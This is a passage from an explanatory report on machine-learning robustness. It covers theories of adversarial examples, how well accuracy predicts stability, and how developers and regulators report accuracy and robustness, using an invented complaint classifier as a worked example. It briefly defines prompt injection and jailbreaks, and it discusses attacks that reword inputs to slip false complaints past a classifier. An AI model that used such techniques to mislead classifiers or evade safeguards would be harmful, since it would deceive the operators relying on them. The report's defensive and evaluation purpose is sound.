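Underspecification explains why a model's accuracy does not determine its stability, but not why an attack can nearly always find a tiny, harmful change to an ordinary network's input. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this but have not agreed on one.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but which help predict the class. A network learns these patterns because they improve accuracy, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image. If this is right, a network should be able to learn the real classes from these patterns alone.

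To test this, the researchers altered each training photograph slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the photograph with that class. Most labels now looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on these photographs classified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The theory also predicts that an attack on one model will often work on another, because both models learn the same patterns from similar data.

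In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions by letting the features overlap. The overlap normally does little harm because few features are present at once. But if 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 moves the target by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

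If this theory is right, networks whose features overlap less should be more robust, and adversarial training should reduce overlap. Gorton and Lewis confirmed both in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units, except that one arrangement of paired, opposite features was less vulnerable than expected. In the image network ResNet-18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training. A tool for separating overlapping features worked better on robust versions of the network, which suggests less overlap but does not measure it directly. Nobody has yet shown that reducing overlap makes a full-size network robust.

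Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, for a given input to a convolutional network with random parameters, before any training, a single step along the gradient flips the output with a probability of at least 95%. The length of the step is roughly the length of the input vector divided by √d, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design, where d is the number of values in the input. Before multiplying by that constant, the step is about 1.8% of the input's length for a small photograph with 3,072 values and about 0.26% for a larger one with 150,528 values.

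A simplified version of the proof follows the gradient continuously:

1. With high probability, the size of the network's output is at most a.
2. The gradient at the input has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.
4. Following the gradient that far therefore moves the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output changes sign.

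The theorem predicts that networks can be vulnerable to small input changes before they have learned any features, and that the relative size of the change needed shrinks as images get larger. It assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on their width and a smooth activation function, so it does not apply to networks that use the common ReLU function. It also does not cover trained networks, so it does not rule out that training removes the weakness.

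**Too many dimensions.** Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They estimate how many dimensions this set fills from the variances λ along its main directions:

dimension = (Σλ)²/Σλ²

A set of images has an effective dimension of 10 if it varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. Real photographs of one class have an effective dimension of about 10. For the inputs that an ordinary network confidently classifies as "cat", it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Most of these inputs look like noise to people, and they fill so much of the space that a photograph of a dog is always close to one of them.

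The theory predicts that more robust networks will have smaller dimensions and that their class regions will be further from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 networks, although the dimension was about 250 even in the most robust ones. The result is a correlation, because the developers had not trained any of these networks to reduce the dimension. The smaller dimension may make a network robust, or adversarial training may produce both properties separately.

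These explanations partly overlap. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition also accounts for the relabelling experiment, because an attack activates combinations of useful features. Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features alone do not explain why the whole region shrinks in robust networks. The most useful experiment would be to reduce either feature overlap or the region's dimension in a full-size network without training it on attacks, then measure its robust accuracy. Until someone does this, developers cannot use any of these theories in place of an attack to estimate robustness.

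### Accuracy does predict some kinds of stability

A higher test score is still useful evidence that a model will handle natural changes in its data better. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on ordinary test data and on data from new conditions, such as newly collected photographs or images from wildlife cameras in new places. Models that were more accurate on the ordinary data were usually more accurate on the new data too, and the relationship was often nearly linear. The pattern was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue images from a different hospital.

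Performance can drop sharply despite this correlation. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review in which 81% of published external tests of radiology systems showed lower performance, and about a quarter showed an AUC drop of at least 0.10. These tests used new datasets, not slightly altered images. The best model in the original test may remain the best after such a drop and still not be good enough.

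The correlation is also compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' result. Their ResNet-50 copies classified about 20% of heavily pixelated images correctly, while a family of larger networks that was ten points more accurate on clean images classified about 55% correctly. So clean accuracy helps predict robustness when models differ widely, but it cannot be used to tell which copies are more robust when their clean scores are almost identical.

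Models with zero worst-case robustness can still differ in how often natural changes flip their answers. Consider two linear models in which the worst allowed change lowers the score by 1.0. Suppose a complaint scores 0.8 in model A and 0.4 in model B, and natural changes shift the score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.3. Such a change flips model A's answer about 0.4% of the time and model B's about 9% of the time. An attacker can flip both, because the worst allowed change is larger than either score. A buyer can therefore use clean accuracy as a first filter for a system that faces only natural variation, but not for one that people have a reason to deceive.

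### How often small changes cause harm

Nobody knows how often small input changes cause real harm. Incident reports normally describe an outcome, such as a missed cancer or a refused refund, so they seldom identify a small input change as the cause. To trace an outcome to such a change, an investigator needs the exact input, the same version of the model, and a rerun in which a slightly different input gives the right answer.

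If an investigator reruns a misclassified case with a slightly changed input and the error disappears, this shows that the case was sensitive to small changes, but not that a blurred photograph or a typing error caused the original mistake. Every classifier with a threshold has some cases close to it, and a small change will reverse many of the errors among them. To establish the cause, the investigator would also need to know what the input would have looked like without the blur or typing error.

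Incident records can also miss harm. A patient whose melanoma the software labelled benign will probably never learn that a second photograph would have triggered a warning. Staff may correct many other unstable outputs before they harm anyone, and those cases may go unrecorded too.

Laboratory results alone cannot show how many errors a deployed system will cause. If the invented company received 5,000 unusually worded complaints a year, a six-point drop in accuracy on them would mean about 300 more wrong decisions. All 300 would reach customers without review, but only 30 would if staff corrected 90% of them. The real figure depends on how often such wording occurs and what people do with the output, and developers rarely publish either.

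Organisations that use these systems could collect better evidence with little extra effort. The 79 lesions with repeated photographs in Young and colleagues' study came from routine care, so a clinic could run its software on every photograph it already takes and count how often its results for the same lesion disagree. It would then have to follow the patients to find out how many received the wrong treatment.

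## Reporting accuracy and robustness to users, buyers and regulators

A clinic that counted how often its results disagree would still have to publish the count in a form that patients, buyers and regulators can use. Which number it publishes matters because the same test results can support very different claims about accuracy.

### One system, three accuracy figures

The language model got 940 of the invented company's 1,000 test complaints right, and 880 right after staff reworded each complaint once. It got 760 right in all eleven versions, the original and ten rewordings. The company could truthfully report the system's accuracy as 94%, 88% or 76%.

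| Figure | What it measures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | Right verdicts on complaints as customers wrote them | 92.5% to 95.5% |
| 88% | Right verdicts after one rewording | 86.0% to 90.0% |
| 76% | Complaints with the right verdict in all eleven versions | 73.4% to 78.6% |

A larger test would narrow the intervals but not bring the three figures closer together. A salesperson would probably quote 94%, while a lawyer for a dissatisfied customer would quote 76%. The 76% figure applies only to these ten rewordings.

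A manager who has to plan staff numbers needs to know the expected accuracy over a year. The company expects unusual wording in a quarter of its complaints, so this accuracy would be about 0.75 × 94% + 0.25 × 88%, or 92.5%.

### What has to accompany the number

A robustness figure is of little use without the details of the test. Results from earlier sections show what can go wrong when a provider leaves one out:

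| Detail | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set and radius | One of Durgule's clothing classifiers got 73% right under attack at a radius of 0.1, but 8% at 0.2. |
| Measure | A classifier that labels every complaint "genuine" has a flip rate of zero. |
| Sample size and interval | 94 right out of 100 and 940 out of 1,000 are both 94%, but the first has a margin of error three times as wide. |
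| Attack strength or proof method | The same network scored 57% against a one-step attack and 44% against AutoAttack. |
| Threshold and its reason | A provider that measured a drop of six points could afterwards declare seven acceptable. |
| Model version and date | Copies of one network with almost the same accuracy on ordinary images differed on pixelated ones. |

### A statement for the complaint classifier

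If the invented company follows its own rules, it will deploy logistic regression instead of the language model, for the reasons in the statement below. The counts of customers that logistic regression wrongly flagged are new, and also invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model | Logistic regression on word counts, version 1.0, tested in November 2026 |
| Use | Flags typed complaints in English that may be false; an employee reads every flagged complaint |
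| Test set | 1,000 complaints from 1,000 customers, newer than the training data; 50 were false |
| Accuracy on original complaints | 92.5% (95% interval 90.9% to 94.1%) |
| Accuracy after one rewording | 89.0% (87.1% to 90.9%) |
| Right in all eleven versions | 81.0% (78.6% to 83.4%) |
| Honest customers wrongly flagged | 60 of 950 on original complaints, 90 of 950 after one rewording |
| Changes tested | Ten rewordings of each complaint by staff, with the facts unchanged |
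| Outside the test | Dictated or translated complaints; deliberate searches for a wording that passes |
| Limit | Accuracy may drop by at most five points after one rewording; the measured drop was 3.5 (2.1 to 4.9). Five points would mean 250 more errors a year, the most that staff can correct. |
| Reason for the method | A language model scored 94%, 88% and 76% on the same three measures (intervals as above). Its lead on original complaints was 1.5 points (−0.1 to 3.1), short of the required two, and its six-point drop broke the limit. Logistic regression also shows which words counted against a customer. |
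| Next test | After any retraining, and by November 2027 at the latest; the head of complaints is responsible |

A reader can use the figures in this statement to disagree with the company and argue that the language model is worth its running costs. With 20,000 complaints a year, a quarter of them unusually worded, the language model would probably make about 175 fewer mistakes than logistic regression. However, the company used the same complaints to choose the model and to estimate its accuracy, so new complaints would provide a fairer check.

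### Model cards and fact sheets

The best-known format for such information is the *model card*. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- to two-page record that accompanies a trained model. Its nine sections cover the model, its intended use, relevant factors, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical questions, and warnings or advice for users.

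Most of the company's statement would fit into these sections. "Metrics" covers performance measures, decision thresholds and the method for estimating variation. "Factors" covers conditions that may affect performance, including groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and the surroundings. No section is specifically for reporting a perturbation set or a radius. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that machine learning had no standard stress tests or standard format for reporting their results, unlike the electronics industry, whose datasheets describe how a component performs under different test conditions.

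Many developers leave the most useful parts of a model card empty. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a substantial gap between the original proposal for model cards and published cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 cards and found that developers filled in the evaluation and limitations sections much less often than the training section.

Model cards may also suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs, a concern that *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) describes. For example, a customer who was refused a refund would learn little from a line about decision thresholds.

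*Fact sheets*, which IBM researchers proposed in 2018, resemble the declarations of conformity that manufacturers issue for other products. The supplier describes a complete AI service, which may contain several models, and answers questions about its performance, safety and security. Describing the whole service suits buyers better than describing a single model if, for example, a spelling corrector changes each complaint before it reaches the classifier, because robustness then depends on both the corrector and the classifier.

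In the EU, the instructions for use of a high-risk system must state its levels of accuracy and robustness, and a provider could use a statement like the company's with few changes. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) proposes combining cards with the EU's documentation duties, so that developers do not have to write everything twice.

### What the laboratories' system cards contain

Developers of the leading language models publish much longer documents. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) has more than 200 pages on the model's abilities, safeguards and behaviour. Its main table of test results gives each result as a single figure without an interval, and most of these figures are averages over five runs.

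Anthropic does give standard errors for two sets of computer tasks, and they show how much the calculation method matters. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 attempted each of 66 tasks 15 times and succeeded in 55.8% of attempts. Anthropic puts the standard error at 1.6 to 2 points for each of the four models it tested. The simple formula for 990 independent attempts gives almost exactly the lower figure:

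√(0.558 × 0.442/990) ≈ 0.016

Fifteen attempts at one task are rarely independent. If Anthropic used the simple formula, which assumes they are, the standard error is probably too small for a buyer who wants to know how the model would do on similar new tasks.

On the other set, Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 52.6% of 700 attempts at 70 tasks. The simple formula would give an uncertainty of 1.9 points, but Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5. It explains that a given model solves two-thirds of these tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of tasks, and repeating the same tasks would hardly reduce it.

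The card also shows why a reported score needs an exact description of the system tested. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical parameters and differ only in their safeguards, yet Mythos scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, five points more than Fable. Anthropic also warns that on DRACO, a test in which another language model grades research reports, the choice of grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking.

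Repeated runs do not measure the effect of rewording, and no heading in the card's contents list refers to reworded or mistyped inputs. The headings that mention robustness concern safeguards and *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. The "Robustness" chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise consists of sections on prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. A buyer would not find tests of typing errors in that chapter.

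Google spreads the information over several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) model card has a table of results but refers readers to a separate page for the methods. For the newer Gemini 4 Argon, the company published a model card and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card with an update on 13 October.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* reports scores based only on the model's first attempt at each question. Google averages several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce variation. Most figures for competing models come from their own developers, who may have used different prompts or settings, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

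A general-purpose model may have no typical input, so each buyer should test it before making a final decision. But that does not explain why the laboratories provide no general test. Romanou and colleagues, who are outside these companies, measured how much accuracy Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 lost when questions contained typing errors. A developer could publish the same measurement for every new model.

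### Public summaries of medical devices

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a medical device, it usually publishes a summary of the evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 of these summaries for AI devices. Of these, 46.7% omitted the study design, 53.3% omitted the sample size, and 81.6% omitted the number of sites that took part.

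Without a sample size, a reader cannot calculate a confidence interval for a reported accuracy. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 participants. An accuracy of 94% on 300 independent cases has a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. The smallest study had five participants, and even if all five answers were right, the interval would extend down to 48%.

Reporting remains incomplete for newer devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of the devices' summaries gave complete figures for *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients the device detects, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it identifies as healthy.

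These audits measure only what is disclosed publicly. A manufacturer may have given the FDA much more evidence than the public summary contains, including a sample size that the summary omits. But hospitals choosing between devices may have only the summary. Lui and Wang (2026) suggest in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that even a technically detailed summary may give outsiders few ways to assess a device, though they present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

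Public documents in Japan have similar gaps. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that 16 of 20 approved products gave only the number of cases in their performance studies, with no breakdown by sex, age or ethnicity. One of the 20, which finds lung nodules, had results for four makes of scanner. Its sensitivity was 65% to 69% on each make, but false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.9 per patient. This detail is useful because a hospital using the make with the most false alarms would know to check its own rate, even though the difference may come from the patients and not the scanners.

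### Tools that stop being maintained

A reader who doubts a robustness figure may want to repeat the test, which requires working software. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 free tools for testing robustness. On 21 January 2026, only five were active. Of the others, 22 had received no changes to their main code for at least 180 days, and the owner of one had archived it.

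The estimated median time before a tool became inactive was 40.6 months, and the estimated chance of staying active for five years was about 30%. CleverHans, a well-known collection of attacks, was inactive despite having more than 6,400 "stars" from users of the code-sharing site GitHub.

Owotogbe and colleagues point out that inactive tools can still work, and some may be inactive because they are complete. But a tool may stop running when the software it depends on changes. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, almost three times the median active life of these tools. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore recommend recording the exact version of the tool, its maintenance status, the date, and the versions of the other software it needs.

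A provider can go further and store a complete copy of the test environment. An auditor could then check years later whether the provider reported the original result correctly. By then, the old attacks might be much weaker than current ones, so the auditor would also need a new test to find out whether the system is still robust.

### Reasons for publishing less

One reason developers have for not publishing robustness figures is that no common measure exists. A company that reports a drop of six points may look worse than a competitor that ran an easier test or none. Only shared tests will remove this disadvantage, but the company can reduce it by publishing its perturbation set so that buyers can ask competitors to run the same test.

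Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding details of the tests. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may keep its training techniques private, but the number of test cases and the kinds of change tested reveal almost nothing about those techniques. Publishing all the test cases would let developers train on them, so the company could publish a few examples and show the full set only to an auditor.

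Some developers fear that disclosure would help attackers, and a list of wordings that get false complaints accepted would do so. The success rate and the general type of attack reveal much less, although attackers might still infer from a very low robust accuracy that the system is worth the effort. Withholding them also gives little protection against simple attacks that anyone can try, such as rewording a complaint and sending it again. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rate and give the successful examples to the regulator and the people who repair the system.

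Good documentation can also benefit the developer. *What's documented in AI?* found that model cards moderately affected how often people downloaded a model. This finding does not show that users would reward a company for publishing bad results.

### How people understand the figures

Experiments suggest that whether intervals and several accuracy figures confuse ordinary readers, another common worry, depends more on how a developer presents the numbers than on how many there are.

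Percentages mislead even experts. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) describes a test of 160 gynaecologists, who were told that 1% of women have breast cancer, that a mammogram detects 90% of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. Only 21% of the doctors knew that about one in ten women with a positive result has cancer. After they learned to turn the percentages into counts of women, 87% answered correctly.

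The invented company could likewise use counts to tell customers that the system wrongly flags about 6 in 100 honest complaints, or 9 to 10 in 100 if the wording is unusual, and that an employee reads every flagged complaint. Most customers would need nothing more, but the company would make the full statement available to those who did.

Reporting an interval seems to do little harm to trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues ran experiments with 5,780 people. Adding a numerical range to a fact, such as the unemployment rate, reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly. Vague verbal warnings that the number was uncertain reduced trust more.

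Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. Employees told only the 94% accuracy figure might therefore overrule the complaint classifier less often than those also told the 76% robustness figure. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used predictions about speed dating and did not include robustness figures.

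### Updating the figures

Published figures can go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), ten weeks after the date on the 5.1 card.

Laboratories sometimes correct their cards after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 has a change log, dated two days after publication, that lists corrections to mislabelled charts and a wrongly stated setting. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card after six days, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. These changes improve the description of old tests but do not replace new ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that cards may include updated evaluations when a model changes, but it does not commit the company to including them.

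Medical device manufacturers can agree on future changes with the FDA through a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes which parts of the model they may alter and how they will test the result. Only 16.7% of the devices authorised in 2024 were reported to have one.

In most cases, whoever changes the system should repeat the tests and update the figures. Under the AI Act, this is normally the provider, but a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This is harder to manage when a supplier changes a hosted model without telling customers. A buyer can require advance notice in the contract and run a small fixed set of complaints through the model every week to detect unannounced changes.
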